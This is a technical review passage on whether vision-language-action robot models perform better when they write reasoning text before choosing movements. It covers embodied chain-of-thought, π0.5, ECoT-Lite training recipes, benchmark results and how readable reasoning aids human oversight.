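# Whether reasoning before acting helps or hurts vision-language-action models

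## What does it mean for a robot model to reason before acting?

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction in ordinary language and outputs robot movements. Developers build most VLAs from a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and outputs text, so that the robot can use what the VLM learned from the web about objects like plates and drawers. There is far less robot data to learn from. Many VLAs output movements directly. Others first write the next step ("pick up the plate"), a description of the scene, or a whole plan. This is the model's reasoning text, and "reasoning before acting" means writing it and then choosing a movement that depends on it. Researchers disagree about whether reasoning text improves the movements. It also takes time to write, and in some experiments it makes the robot perform worse.

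### One call of the model

A VLA runs in separate calls. *TacitVLA* (Lu, You and colleagues, 2026) defines a call as the model taking in a context and returning one action chunk, a short sequence of movements. The context holds the instruction, the camera views, the robot's state (such as its joint angles) and any history the system keeps. The robot carries out part or all of the chunk, the cameras take new images, and the next call begins. Physical Intelligence's announcement of its household-robot model, *π0.5* (2025), gives the chunk length as 50 steps, or one second of movement.

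During the call, the network cuts each image into patches and converts the patches and words into tokens, the units that a language model processes. The tokens pass through the backbone, the large network that the VLA inherits from its VLM. At every layer, each token can use information from other tokens, so by the last layer the representation of a patch showing a plate also depends on the instruction to clear the table.

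The model then outputs movements in one of two main ways. OpenVLA, an open model from 2024, outputs them as tokens. It divides the range of each dimension of movement into 256 bins, gives each bin its own token, and needs seven tokens for one step of the arm. Newer models more often add an action expert, a part of the network that turns the backbone's internal representation into continuous movements. The expert in π0.5 has 300 million parameters. It starts from random noise and refines the whole chunk in ten passes, a technique called flow matching. *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works by Kadam and Parsa (2026), calls flow matching the current default in frontier systems.

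Text comes out more slowly, and the reason is in how language models define it. The probability of a text is a product with one factor per token:

p(w₁, …, wₙ) = p(w₁) · p(w₂ | w₁) · … · p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The network needs the fourth token to choose the fifth, so each token requires its own pass through the backbone, and the passes cannot run in parallel. In *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024) added reasoning text that raised the number of tokens OpenVLA had to generate per step from 7 to 350. The extra tokens add to latency, the time from taking the camera images to having the action chunk ready. Because the network can process existing text all at once, they could save time by reusing an earlier plan instead of generating it again.

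### Two ways to write the policy

Let o stand for the observation, l for the instruction, r for the reasoning text and a for the action chunk. A direct policy is a single conditional distribution:

p(a | o, l)

Training adjusts the network until the movements in human demonstrations become probable under it. This is end-to-end training in its plainest form, with no required intermediate step. A text-first policy splits the job in two:

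p(r, a | o, l) = p(r | o, l) · p(a | o, l, r)

The model writes its reasoning r from the observation o and the instruction l, then chooses an action a based on o, l and r. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compare this with the action-first order, p(a | o, l) · p(r | o, l, a), in which the model chooses an action and then writes an explanation.

The two orders are equivalent in probability, since any joint distribution over r and a factors either way, but they require the network to learn different things. With the text first, the network learns to act given a text, so an error in the text can cause an error in the movement. If the action comes first, the network learns to act from the observation and instruction alone, and a bad explanation can't affect the movement in that call because the action has already been generated.

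The model writes r from o and l, so r gives the action expert no information about the room that was not already in the images and the instruction. As Lu and colleagues write, reading the text at deployment adds computation but not information. If the text helps, the benefit has to come from the extra computation, from splitting one hard mapping into two easier ones, or from what the network learned while training to write it.

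That last possibility is easy to overlook because the same text can serve several purposes. Lu and colleagues distinguish three. During training, the text is a target, and learning to predict it changes the backbone's representation (reasoning supervision). On long tasks, it can serve as memory, a written list of finished subtasks that records what the cameras no longer show, such as how many times the robot has pressed a button. At deployment, the model uses it as an input when generating actions. A developer can keep the first use without the third by training the model on reasoning text and never having it write any at deployment.

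π0.5 departs from the standard text-first formula in one respect. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, the technical paper on the model, factor the policy as

p(r | o, l) · p(a | o, r)

The second factor leaves out the original instruction, so the movements depend on the images and the subtask, a short step in words that takes a few seconds to carry out, but not directly on what the user said. If the instruction is "clear the table but leave the blue cup" and the model writes "pick up the cup", the part that chooses the movement has no way to recover the exception. In *RT-H*, Belkhale, Ding and colleagues (2024) instead kept the task description as an input to both stages, on the grounds that the action stage often needs it to finish the job. An advantage of leaving it out is that an overseer who reads the subtask has seen all the language that the action stage receives.

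### "Clear the table" in four designs

Take a table with two plates, a cup and an empty food carton on it, and a robot with the instruction "clear the table".

A direct VLA receives the images and those three words and outputs a second of arm movement towards one of the plates. The network may well represent the order of the steps internally, but only as vectors, which nobody can read off.

Some VLAs, such as π0.5, first write a subtask like "pick up the plate" and then output the movements for it. The model updates the subtask less often than it outputs movements, so one subtask can cover several chunks of movements. Once the plate is in the gripper, the subtask should change to something like "put the plate in the sink".

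In the longer chain used by Zawalski and colleagues, the model restates the task, lists a plan, names the current subtask, and gives a low-level movement such as "move left". It then writes the pixel position of the gripper and the name and bounding box of every object in view before producing the seven action tokens. The coordinates are included because a model cannot write correct bounding boxes without using the image, whereas it can write a sensible-sounding plan for clearing a table whatever is on it.

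The fourth design uses a separate VLM as a planner, which reasons about the steps and gives subtasks to a VLA. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes such a pair. Its planner breaks up the task, judges when each step is complete, and can call tools such as web search. In the paper's example, "Pack the suitcase for a trip to London", the planner consults the itinerary and the weather forecast and sends the VLA the instruction "pack the rain jacket into the luggage". The VLA can then write its own text, first a shorter step ("pick up the rain jacket from the wardrobe") and then primitive motions such as "close the gripper". For the carton on the table, a planner of this kind could look up the local recycling rules before deciding where it goes.

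Reasoning text ranges from a four-word subtask to hundreds of tokens that include coordinates. In self-driving models that share the VLA design, it is usually a chain of causation linking what is on the road to the manoeuvre. Some developers have their models reason without words. *Latent Reasoning VLA* (2026) sorts models by whether they reason in explicit text, images, or continuous internal vectors. Reasoning in vectors, called latent reasoning, takes less computation than generating text, but people can't read it.

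### From language planners to embodied chain-of-thought

The idea is older than the VLA. In *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022) built SayCan, in which a language model chose among 551 possible skills for a kitchen robot, each with a short description such as "find a sponge". The language model scored how likely each description was as the next step. A second, learned function estimated whether the skill would succeed from the robot's current position, and the system multiplied the two numbers and ran the skill with the highest product. The success estimate kept the robot from trying to pick up an apple in a room without one. Separate networks controlled the robot's movements, so the language only specified which skill to use. In 2023, RT-2, the first VLA, used one network to output actions directly, without having to produce text first. RT-H brought back the language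 step a year later, but used it to describe much smaller movements. Belkhale and colleagues noticed that "pour a cup" and "pick up a coke can" require the same motions until the robot grasps the object, and reasoned that phrases like "move arm forward" would let the tasks share data. They automatically extracted more than 2,500 such phrases from records of the robot's motion. A few months later, Zawalski and colleagues combined plans, subtasks, motions and object positions in the embodied chain-of-thought described above. They used other AI models to label 2.5 million steps of robot data in seven days, and reported a gain of 28 percentage points over OpenVLA.

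### Scores and benchmarks

Most experiments report a success rate, the share of attempts in which the robot completes the task. For long tasks, researchers often prefer a progress score, which gives partial credit. When the Gemini Robotics team asked a robot to put a bottle on the bottom shelf of a wardrobe, they gave 1.0 for completing the task, 0.75 for moving the bottle towards the wardrobe and 0.5 for grasping it. Progress scores give more information per trial, but a higher score can reflect either more completed tasks or more partly completed ones, and a progress score in one paper is not comparable with a success rate in another.

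Real-robot trials are slow, so studies often include few of them. Black and colleagues ran 10 trials per policy and task in some comparisons, while Zawalski and colleagues ran 314 per approach. For a robot that succeeds half the time, the standard error of its measured success rate is about 16 percentage points with 10 trials and about 3 with 314.

Simulation avoids this problem. LIBERO, the most widely reported benchmark, has four suites of ten simulated tasks each, testing spatial layout, objects, goals and long sequences. The usual 50 episodes per task add up to 2,000 attempts. But recent models score between 97% and 98.6% on it, according to Kadam and Parsa, which leaves almost no room for reasoning text to raise the scores.

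*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes LIBERO harder by changing seven things about the tasks: object layout, camera viewpoint, the robot's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, lighting, background and sensor noise. Modest changes to viewpoint or starting pose cut some models' scores from 95% to below 30%. With the instruction blanked out, a strong model did about as well as before on the object suite. When the instruction asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, robots tended to go for the soup anyway. A model can evidently do well on parts of LIBERO without using the instruction, so a high score there is weak evidence that it understands instructions.

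Scores on LIBERO-Plus have since risen, though a gap with LIBERO remains. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that one model scored 96.75% on LIBERO and 80.03% across the 10,030 variants of LIBERO-Plus, with one attempt at each variant and no further training. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus, 2.1 points above π0.5, for a model trained to predict future observations as well as actions.

SimplerEnv addresses a different problem, that simulated results may not carry over to real robots. In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) built simulated copies of two common real setups, the Google Robot and the WidowX arm, and tested models trained on real data both in simulation and on the real robots. The scores correlated strongly. Their goal was to rank models correctly, so the gap between two models' SimplerEnv scores is more informative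 than either score alone. *E-TTS* (2026) describes the benchmark's two modes. Visual matching makes the simulated scene look like the real one, and variant aggregation varies lighting, textures and distracting objects.

### Checkable designs

Reasoning text matters for oversight as well as performance. A checkable design has a readable step between perception and movement that a person or program can inspect or block before the robot moves. If the text reads "pick up the knife" and a child is at the table, the person or program can stop the arm.

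Not every model that produces text has reasoning that people can check before the robot moves. An action-first model writes its explanation after choosing the action, so the explanation cannot contribute to that choice. Latent reasoning happens before the action, but nobody can read it. A text-first model writes readable reasoning before the action, but the developer still has to make the robot wait for the check, and the movements have to follow the text, which has to be tested.

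Checkable designs also differ in how easy they are to check. SayCan could choose only from a fixed list of skills, so a program could approve or forbid each one in advance. A person can correct RT-H while the robot is working by replacing "move arm forward" with "move arm left". A person could read a 350-token chain of reasoning, but not fast enough to check one live at every step, so another program would have to do it.

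Whether developers keep a readable reasoning step depends largely on how well robots perform with it. So far, they have added reasoning text mainly because they expected it to make robots more capable. Zawalski and colleagues lead with the gain in success rate and then mention that humans can correct the robot more easily, and the Gemini Robotics team likewise lists interpretability as a benefit beyond the performance gains. As long as the text helps robots complete enough additional tasks to justify producing it, developers can gain oversight with little extra sacrifice. If a model that acts without reasoning text clears the table just as reliably and faster, keeping the readable step slows the robot down, and the developer needs a customer, a regulator or a safety case to justify the delay.

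## How much does reasoning first improve performance?

Published gains range from zero on short tasks to about 40 percentage points on some multi-step tasks. The larger figures probably overstate the benefit of reasoning text. Few studies compare a model that writes reasoning text with one trained the same way without it. More often, researchers remove the text from a model built to use it, or compare their model with others trained on different data.

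### The first large gain

The 2024 experiment by Zawalski and colleagues had a better-matched baseline than most. They started from BridgeData V2, a set of recordings of a WidowX arm moving objects on a tabletop. The recordings included images, instructions and movements but no reasoning, so they built a pipeline to add it. A VLM described each scene, and an object detector drew boxes around the objects in the description. They derived phrases describing the arm's movements from its recorded positions. Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, then used the instruction, the scene description and the movements to write a plan and a subtask for each step.

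The pipeline worked from finished recordings, so its movement phrases describe what the robot went on to do. If a training example contains "move left", the arm is about to move left. A deployed model has to predict that phrase from the images, and it can be wrong. The model therefore learns to choose movements using text that is more reliable than the text it will write once deployed.

The tests used a real WidowX arm. Some tasks resembled the training data, while others involved unfamiliar spatial relations, objects or instructions. The baseline was OpenVLA, trained on the same Bridge recordings as the reasoning model. With the reasoning chain, success rose from 44% to 66% in one set of results and from 30% to 64% in the other. With 314 trials per approach, the standard error of the difference in success rates is at most about 4 points, so the overall gain of 28 points is very unlikely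 to be due to chance.

Zawalski and colleagues also tried a naive version that wrote a plan and subtasks without locating anything in the image, and it did worse than the full reasoning chain. They found no gain from the full chain in SimplerEnv, where the standard WidowX tasks are short and simple.

The baseline, OpenVLA, is also out of date. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026), from Xiaomi Robotics and several universities, compares Zawalski and colleagues' 2024 method with newer models on real robots. The 2024 method averaged 24% success, and π0.5 averaged 53%. This isn't evidence against reasoning text, because π0.5 differs in many other ways, including its action expert and training data. But the 28-point gain over OpenVLA is weak evidence of how much the same text would help a model that already succeeds about twice as often as the 2024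 method.

### Longer tasks

If writing down the next step helps, it should help most on tasks with many steps. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* tested this on 31 multi-step tasks: 8 for ALOHA (a pair of tabletop arms), 9 for a pair of Franka arms, and 14 for the Apollo humanoid. Most instructions spell out the steps, as in "Open the middle drawer, then left, then right", but a few state only a goal, such as "pack all the gifts". Scoring usually requires the correct order; for example, a robot that starts with the wrong drawer gets zero on the drawer task.

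The team ran the same trained model with its thinking mode on and off. They interleaved the trials on the same robot so that changes in the lighting or hardware would affect both modes. Progress scores were higher with thinking on. The team calls the margin "sizable" in the text but doesn't give a number there.

Their explanation is that splitting one hard mapping into two easier ones makes the model more robust. Without thinking, the model has to turn a long instruction and images directly into joint movements. With thinking on, it first turns "sorting clothes" into a phrase like "move gripper to the left so that it is closer to the clothes". The backbone should be good at this step, because it resembles what a VLM learns from the web. The model then only has to learn how to carry out a short, concrete phrase.

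This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it. Extra computation in each call or better tracking of which steps are finished could also raise the scores. Most of the benchmark's instructions already list the steps, so on those tasks the model has little to break down and mainly has to work out which step it is on. The team's example from Apollo fits the tracking explanation. A water bottle slipped out of the robot's right hand and landed near its left, and the model then wrote an instruction to pick it up with the left hand.

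Turning on thinking had mixed effects on the companion VLM, which answers questions about images but doesn't move a robot. Its average rose from 60.2 to 66.5 on question-answering benchmarks and from 47.1 to 52.6 on spatial pointing, but its score on BLINK, a test of visual perception, fell from 65.2 to 57.8.

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking VLA*, give figures for each task. Their model, ThinkingVLA, first writes a short text about what the scene should look like next. It then generates an image of that future scene, writes a second text about how to get there, and finally chooses the movements. They tested it on an ALOHA robot with 50 demonstrations and 20 trials per task, and then removed parts of the chain. The success rates, in per cent, were:

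| Version | Hang cup | Arrange blocks | Place cubes | Make breakfast | Assemble equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full chain | 90 | 90 | 85 | 70 | 90 |
| No first text | 90 | 90 | 80 | 55 | 80 |
| No second text | 90 | 80 | 75 | 45 | 60 |
| Predicted image only | 90 | 80 | 75 | 40 | 50 |
| Subtask text only | 90 | 85 | 75 | 45 | 50 |

Hanging a cup takes one step, and every version succeeded 90% of the time. On the two long tasks, making breakfast and assembling an equation, the full chain beat the image-only and subtask-only versions by 25 to 40 percentage points. Each task had 20 trials, so the 40-point gap is 18 successes against 10, which is hard to attribute to chance. The 25-point gap, 14 against 9, is much weaker evidence.

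Every version in the table does some reasoning, so the table can't show how much the whole chain improves performance. Another result from the same tests suggests that the gaps between versions overstate the benefit of reasoning. Lu and colleagues also ran π0.5, which they describe as a model with subtask prediction. It scored 60% and 80% on the two long tasks, compared with 45% and 50% for ThinkingVLA with only its subtask text. A stripped-down ThinkingVLA is evidently a poor stand-in for a good model that uses less reasoning. With its full chain, ThinkingVLA beat π0.5 by 10 points on each task, or two trials in 20.

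Training data mattered at least as much as the reasoning. When Lu and colleagues skipped the stage in which ThinkingVLA learns to act from a broad mix of robot recordings, success on the equation task fell by 50 points, more than when they removed any part of the reasoning chain.

The ThinkingVLA evaluation also covered 20 tasks from RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, with 100 attempts at each task in an easy and a hard setting. X-VLA is a useful comparison because it acts without writing text. In the easy setting, ThinkingVLA's lead over X-VLA grew from 4.3 points on one-step tasks to 10.8 on two-step tasks and 15.4 on three-step tasks. In the hard setting, which randomises the scene, ThinkingVLA was 16.3 points behind on one-step tasks but 3.0 points ahead on two-step tasks and 5.0 ahead on three-step tasks. Against BagelVLA, which also generates text and future images,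 its lead in the easy setting fell from 15.2 points on two-step tasks to 4.2 on three-step tasks.

A gap that widens with task length doesn't prove that the text helps with planning. Suppose a robot completes each step with probability q, and the steps are independent. It then completes a task of n steps with probability

qⁿ

Raising q from 0.90 to 0.95 adds 5 points on a one-step task and about 13 on a three-step task, even if the only improvement is a slightly better grip. As a rough check, ThinkingVLA succeeded on 90.2% of one-step tasks in RoboTwin's easy setting, and X-VLA on 85.9%. If every step in a longer task had these same success rates, ThinkingVLA's lead would be 7.6 points at two steps and 10.0 at three. The actual leads were larger, so the text may well help in another way on long tasks, such as by keeping the robot on the right step. But the larger leads could also come from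 the different objects and movements in the longer tasks, or from other differences between the two models.

### Unfamiliar objects and instructions

Reasoning text might also help on a short task if something in the scene is new. *Guide, Think, Act* (Ling, Lian and colleagues, 2026) introduces GTA-VLA, a model that writes its reasoning in three fields. The task field breaks down the instruction and names the relevant objects. The vision field gives the target's position and the point to grasp, and the robot field sketches the gripper's path as a series of points in the image. An action expert then chooses the movements using the backbone's representation of this text and the current camera images.

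GTA-VLA scored 98.6% on the original LIBERO benchmark, almost level with X-VLA's 98.1%. On the WidowX tasks in SimplerEnv, it led by 81.2% to 76.0%. On a harder version of SimplerEnv that Ling and colleagues made with several kinds of change, its average lead grew to about 9 points, 61.4% against 52.3%.

The lead depended heavily on what had changed. It was 22 points when the robot handled objects that weren't in the training data, 12.5 when the camera moved, and 10.5 when the arm started in a different state and its movements were noisy. It was only 3 points with extra distracting objects on the table and less than 2 with reworded instructions.

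It makes sense that a model would benefit from naming and locating an unfamiliar object before reaching for it. Reworded instructions are easier to handle, because a VLM backbone has already seen many ways of saying the same thing. But the two models also have different backbones and training data, and GTA-VLA learned from about 306,000 recordings with added labels for object positions and gripper paths. Training on those labels could explain some of its advantage with new objects, even if it wrote nothing before moving.

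Instructions can also be made harder by identifying the object indirectly, as in "put away the object that is not a fruit". In the Xiaomi team's real-robot tests, their own model, ERVLA, succeeded on 42% of trials with such instructions and π0.5 on 31%. The two models performed about equally with plain instructions (96% and 97%) and with distracting objects (44% and 45%). ERVLA learned from reasoning text but doesn't need to write any when deployed, so this result supports training on such text more than writing it before acting. But it suggests that reasoning matters more when the robot has to infer which object the user means than when it only has to recognise a synonym.

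### Which parts of the text help

Ling and colleagues removed the three fields in GTA-VLA's reasoning text one at a time and measured success on four SimplerEnv tasks. The success rate was 81.2% with all three fields, 78.1% without the robot field, 68.8% without the task field, and 66.7% without the vision field. Free-form reasoning, which used the same automatically generated labels but not the fixed fields, scored lowest at 65.6%.

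Every percentage in this test is a whole number of successes out of 24, so each task probably had 24 attempts. If so, dropping the robot field led to 3 fewer successes in 96 attempts, all on the block-stacking task. Free-form text did slightly better than the structured version at placing a spoon and placing a carrot. It had a lower average mainly because it succeeded on only 21% of attempts at the eggplant task, compared with 75% for the structured version. Fixed fields may make the model less likely to leave out something the action expert needs, but one task out of four is weak evidence for a general rule about format.

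Three of the four weakened versions of GTA-VLA did worse than X-VLA, which writes no reasoning and scored 76.0% on these tasks. GTA-VLA was about 7 points behind without the task field, 9 without the vision field and 10 with free-form text. The version without the robot field stayed ahead. Removing a field therefore measures how much this system depends on it. The loss might have been much smaller if Ling and colleagues had designed and trained a model without the field from the start.

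*Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* tests the effect of adding reasoning fields to a model that has none. The researchers kept the backbone and action format fixed, varied the text the model learned to write before acting, and measured success on VLABench, a simulated benchmark that includes unfamiliar object categories and instructions that require common sense. The version with no text succeeded 19.0% of the time. Adding only a goal, only a plan or only a subtask lowered the success rate by 0.6 to 1.2 points, which may just be noise. Adding a description of the coming movement raised it by 4.1 points, adding the gripper's future path as image coordinates raised it by 4.8, and adding the full chain raised it by 8.2.

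The two studies seem to disagree about the gripper's path, which was the least useful field in GTA-VLA and the most useful single addition in the VLABench study. Part of the reason may be how each model produces movements. GTA-VLA has an action expert that receives the camera images directly, and Ling and colleagues suggest that it can recover some of the intended motion by itself. The VLABench model writes its movements as tokens straight after the text, so a phrase like "move left 9 cm" already partly determines them.

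The effects of the fields also depend on one another. In the VLABench tests, including a subtask alone did not improve performance, but combining a subtask, a movement description and a gripper path improved it by 7.4 points, more than the movement description or gripper path did alone. Stating the goal may help only if the text also connects it to a movement. That would fit the poor result of Zawalski and colleagues' naive version and the Gemini result, since the Gemini model's text pairs each next step with a description of the motion, such as "left arm moves forward".

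### What an on/off switch can show

Running one trained model with and without its reasoning text keeps the backbone, robot data and learned weights the same, so none of them can explain a difference in performance. If the trials are also interleaved, as the Gemini team's were, the result is good evidence about whether an operator should leave thinking on for that model and those tasks.

A developer deciding whether to build a reasoning model needs to know something else. Let S(on) be the model's success rate with its text and S(off) its success rate with the text switched off. Let S(direct) be the success rate of a separate model that had the same robot data but never saw reasoning text. The developer cares about S(on) − S(direct), which splits into two parts:

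S(on) − S(direct) = [S(on) − S(off)] + [S(off) − S(direct)]

The switch measures only the first bracket. The second can be negative, because a model that always had text during training has never learned to act without it. Its network learned p(a | o, l, r), but with the text switched off it has to produce p(a | o, l). The way researchers make their labels adds to the problem, since a model is likely to depend on text that always described the correct next movement during training.

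Suppose a model succeeds 80% of the time with its reasoning text and 50% without it, while a model trained to act directly would have succeeded 70% of the time. Removing the text lowers performance by 30 points, but training the model to reason improved it by only 10. The other 20 points are lost because the model had learned to rely on the text.

The second bracket can also be positive. Learning to write about objects and plans may improve the backbone in ways that remain when the text is off, and then the on/off comparison understates what the reasoning data contributed. A developer can't tell from an on/off result alone whether it is too high or too low.

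Training can reduce the problem. With reasoning dropout, which the Xiaomi team adopted from *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (2025), the model learns to act both with and without the reasoning text because only some training examples include it. ERVLA uses an explicit marker for each mode, and ThinkingVLA randomly drops each of its two texts during training. Turning reasoning on and off in a model trained this way gives a fairer test, though its training is still divided between two modes.

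In describing its training, the Gemini team doesn't say whether the model also practised acting without thinking. The model can't be badly impaired with thinking off, though, because it beats earlier Gemini robot models on short tasks, and those results lack the "Thinking on" label that the paper gives its thinking results. It may still handle long tasks worse with thinking off than a purely direct model would, so thinking probably helps, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

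The VLABench experiment comes closest to measuring the gain a developer would get from adding reasoning, because its baseline learned to act without text from the beginning. Reasoning raised the score from 19.0% to 27.2%, a gain of 8.2 points. Pretraining on Bridge recordings raised the baseline to 25.2%, which was most of the gain that reasoning had provided without pretraining. Adding the full reasoning chain to the pretrained model then gained only 2.5 points, or 4.0 with reasoning dropout.

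## Does the gain come from writing the reasoning or from training on it?

A robot trained on reasoning text may not need to write any before it acts, which would save the time it takes to generate the text. Several studies test this, and in most of them a robot that trains on the text but doesn't write it keeps a good part of the gain. In the most tightly controlled study, it keeps nearly all of the gain. But writing the text still helped a real robot handle unfamiliar objects, and a robot that has to count its own button presses does badly without written notes.

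The text's three roles, as training target, memory and input to the current action, each need their own test.

Training a model to predict a sentence like "the moka pot is at the front of the counter" makes the network represent where the pot is, which can help the action expert even if the model never writes the sentence. Researchers measure this effect as S(off) − S(direct), which compares two models that both act without writing text, only the first of which was trained to predict it.

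Testing the effect of using the reasoning text as an input requires comparing two models that both learned to predict the text, only one of which uses it to choose the movement. Turning the text off in a trained model is a rough version of this test and has the bias described earlier.

The text's value as memory shows up only on tasks where the robot has to keep track of what it has done.

### π0.5 in unfamiliar rooms

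Black and colleagues ran an early version of these comparisons on a wheeled, two-armed household robot, in mock kitchens and bedrooms that were not in the training data. There were four tasks, scored by points:

- Dishes in the sink (8 points): one for picking up each of four dishes and one for placing it in the sink.
- Item in a drawer (4 points): picking up the item, opening the drawer, putting the item in and closing the drawer.
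- Laundry in the basket (3 points): picking up the clothing, getting it into or onto the basket, and getting it fully inside.
- Making the bed (5 points): straightening the blanket, placing two pillows, and doing both neatly.

They planned 10 trials per task, or 40 for each version of the system, and interleaved the versions. The score is the percentage of available points. Every version used π0.5's process for generating movements, and they differed in where the subtasks came from:

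| Version | Source of the subtasks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Complete π0.5 | π0.5 itself | Best |
| Subtasks in training only | None; the action stage got the overall task | Second-best model |
| No subtask data | None, and none in training | Significantly worse |
| No verbal instructions | A π0.5 trained without coaching examples | Significantly worse |
| No web data | A π0.5 trained without web images and text | Significantly worse |
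| Human | An expert choosing each subtask | Worse than complete π0.5 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4, given a list of common subtasks | Worst |

The second and third versions both act without writing a subtask, but only the second learned from subtask labels. Comparing these two shows how much the training helps, while comparing the first and second shows how much writing the subtask helps. Black and colleagues conclude that writing it has some benefit, but that a significant portion of the benefit comes from having the subtask data in training.

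The second version was also at a disadvantage because it was the complete model with subtask generation switched off. Its action stage was trained on short commands like "pick up the plate" but now received broader ones like "put the dishes in the sink". That makes its second place more impressive, and its gap to first place probably overstates the value of writing out subtasks.

The gap below it has a different weakness. π0.5 learned to predict both subtasks and bounding boxes around the relevant objects. Leaving out the subtask data probably removed the boxes too, so some of the gain may come from learning to locate objects rather than from learning what to do next.

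The other versions test how good the subtasks have to be. To collect the verbal-instruction data, expert users chose each subtask in real time while the learned policy moved the robot's arms. These examples make up only about 11% of the high-level data from mobile robots, but performance fell significantly without them. Removing web data also hurt performance, which suggests that π0.5 relies on general knowledge of objects to choose subtasks.

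GPT-4 came last even though it had a description of the task and a menu of subtasks to choose from. It had not been trained on robot data, so it couldn't know which commands this robot could carry out. (GPT-4 is several years old, and a current model might do much better.) The human result supports the same explanation, since π0.5 beat the expert who was supposed to provide an upper bound. Black and colleagues suggest that the part of the model that picks subtasks learns strategies that help the low-level policy succeed. A person can pick a sensible next step but word it in a way that the arm handles badly.

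Trained planners don't always do better than a human expert. When Physical Intelligence tested Hi Robot, an earlier system, on clearing tables, it measured 77% task progress with the trained planner and 82% with an expert human choosing the steps.

The effect also varied by task. Without subtask data, scores fell substantially on the two kitchen tasks. Scores for putting away laundry, which has fewer steps, depended less on who chose the subtasks. With only ten trials per task, these differences between tasks are much less certain than the overall ranking.

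### Three explanations for the gain

The π0.5 experiment shows that learning from subtasks helps, but not why. *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* sets out three hypotheses and gives each its own training recipes, some of which it groups as ECoT-Lite.

The first hypothesis is that learning to write reasoning improves the network's internal representations. If so, the model should keep the gain even when it writes no reasoning. The ECoT-Lite team tested this in three ways. In reasoning pre-training, the model first learns only to produce reasoning and then only to produce actions. In co-training, it learns both at once, with each batch split evenly between the two. The third method is reasoning dropout, which the Xiaomi team later adopted for ERVLA.

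The second explanation is that the text acts as a curriculum. Mapping "move left" to a leftward movement is easy, and a network that starts there may go on to learn the full problem instead of memorising solutions. To test this, the team put the reasoning before the action during training but did not train the model to predict the reasoning. They call this scaffolding. Again, some training examples had no text, and the deployed model wrote none.

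The third hypothesis is that the content of the reasoning hardly matters and the model benefits from the extra computation of a longer sequence. To test this, the team replaced the reasoning with 100, 200 or 300 empty "thinking tokens".

They tested all of these on LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks, in three versions: the standard one, one with object positions shifted, and one with distracting objects as well. Each model made 13,500 attempts. The team then took the two best text-free recipes to a real WidowX arm, along with the standard VLA and the full reasoning model, for about 111 trials each. The success rates, in per cent, were:

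| Training recipe | Writes text when deployed | LIBERO-90 | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard VLA | No | 67.4 | 50.5 |
| Full reasoning | Yes | 76.6 | 77.5 |
| Reasoning dropout | No | 76.4 | 60.4 |
| Reasoning pre-training | No | 72.8 | 69.4 |
| Scaffolding | No | 70.3 | – |
| Co-training | No | 69.3 | – |
| Empty thinking tokens | No | 63.4 to 63.9 | – |

In simulation, the model trained with dropout did as well without writing out its reasoning as the full reasoning model did with its reasoning written out. Dropout and scaffolding differ only in whether the model has to predict the reasoning during training, and adding that requirement raised the success rate by 6.1 points. Just having the reasoning in context during training raised it by 2.9 points over the standard VLA, which gives some support to the curriculum idea, but most of the gain required learning to produce the reasoning.

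Empty tokens made the model worse, which is limited evidence against the third hypothesis. The model can process them all in a single pass, so they add computation without the chain of steps involved in writing a sentence. The LIBERO-90 model was also small, at about 1 billion parameters.

The weak result for co-training is odd, because that model saw the same reasoning data as the others. The team guesses that it learned reasoning and action with largely separate parameters, and that it had already learned a poor mapping from images to actions by the time the reasoning produced useful representations. After pre-training, by contrast, the model had to learn actions with parameters it already used for reasoning. If that's right, different kinds of "reasoning supervision" vary a lot in value, and the failure of one is little evidence about the others.

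On the real robot, the text-free models kept less of the gain. Full reasoning beat the standard VLA by 27 points, pre-training by about 19, and dropout by about 10. Each model's standard error is between 4 and 5 points, so full reasoning's lead over pre-training could be due to chance, but its 17-point lead over dropout probably isn't.

Results on individual tasks suggest what effect the reasoning text had. When the instruction was to reach for a ketchup bottle, a wrench or a mallet, the full reasoning model succeeded in 67% of trials, the dropout model in 22% and the pre-training model in none. The full reasoning model also did better when the target was high up. But when the robot had to put a mushroom or carrot to the left or right of the other, the dropout and pre-training models, which act without writing reasoning, succeeded every time, while the full reasoning model succeeded in 75%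 of trials. Each figure comes from only 8 to 12 trials, but the results fit the failures the team observed. The dropout model tended to pick up the wrong object or bump into obstacles, while the full reasoning model's text included bounding boxes and reasons for its movements.

The team attributes the difference between the simulator and the real robot to LIBERO-90 being narrow. The plans and object labels for a given task hardly change, so a network can learn them during training. The Bridge recordings used for the real robot cover thousands of tasks, and a network that has not learned the right reasoning for a new scene may have to work it out before acting. This explanation would also fit the GTA-VLA results, where the largest lead came with objects missing from the training data.

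Some developers now combine the recipes. *EgoLAP* (2026) randomly assigns each training example that has reasoning attached to one of three uses. Half of these examples train the model to act directly without the reasoning text, a quarter provide the text before the action only as context, and a quarter also train the model to predict the text. The stated purpose is to stop the VLM from overfitting to reasoning.

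### One change to the attention mask

Both studies leave room for doubt. The π0.5 comparison switched off text in a model trained to use it, and the ECoT-Lite recipes differed in their mix of training examples as well as their use of text. Lu and colleagues designed TacitVLA to avoid both problems.

The starting point is the usual design with an action expert, in which an attention mask controls which of the backbone's tokens the action expert can attend to. Each training example contains the context, the reasoning text, and the correct actions as tokens, in that order. The backbone learns to predict the reasoning text and the action tokens. The mask always hides the action tokens from the action expert, because they encode the actions it is supposed to predict.

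The team then trains three policies on each benchmark:

1. The text-first policy lets the action expert look at the context and the reasoning text.
2. The masked policy, TacitVLA, trains on the same sequences with the same loss, but the action expert can't look at the reasoning text.
3. The no-reasoning policy has the same architecture and robot data but no reasoning text in training.

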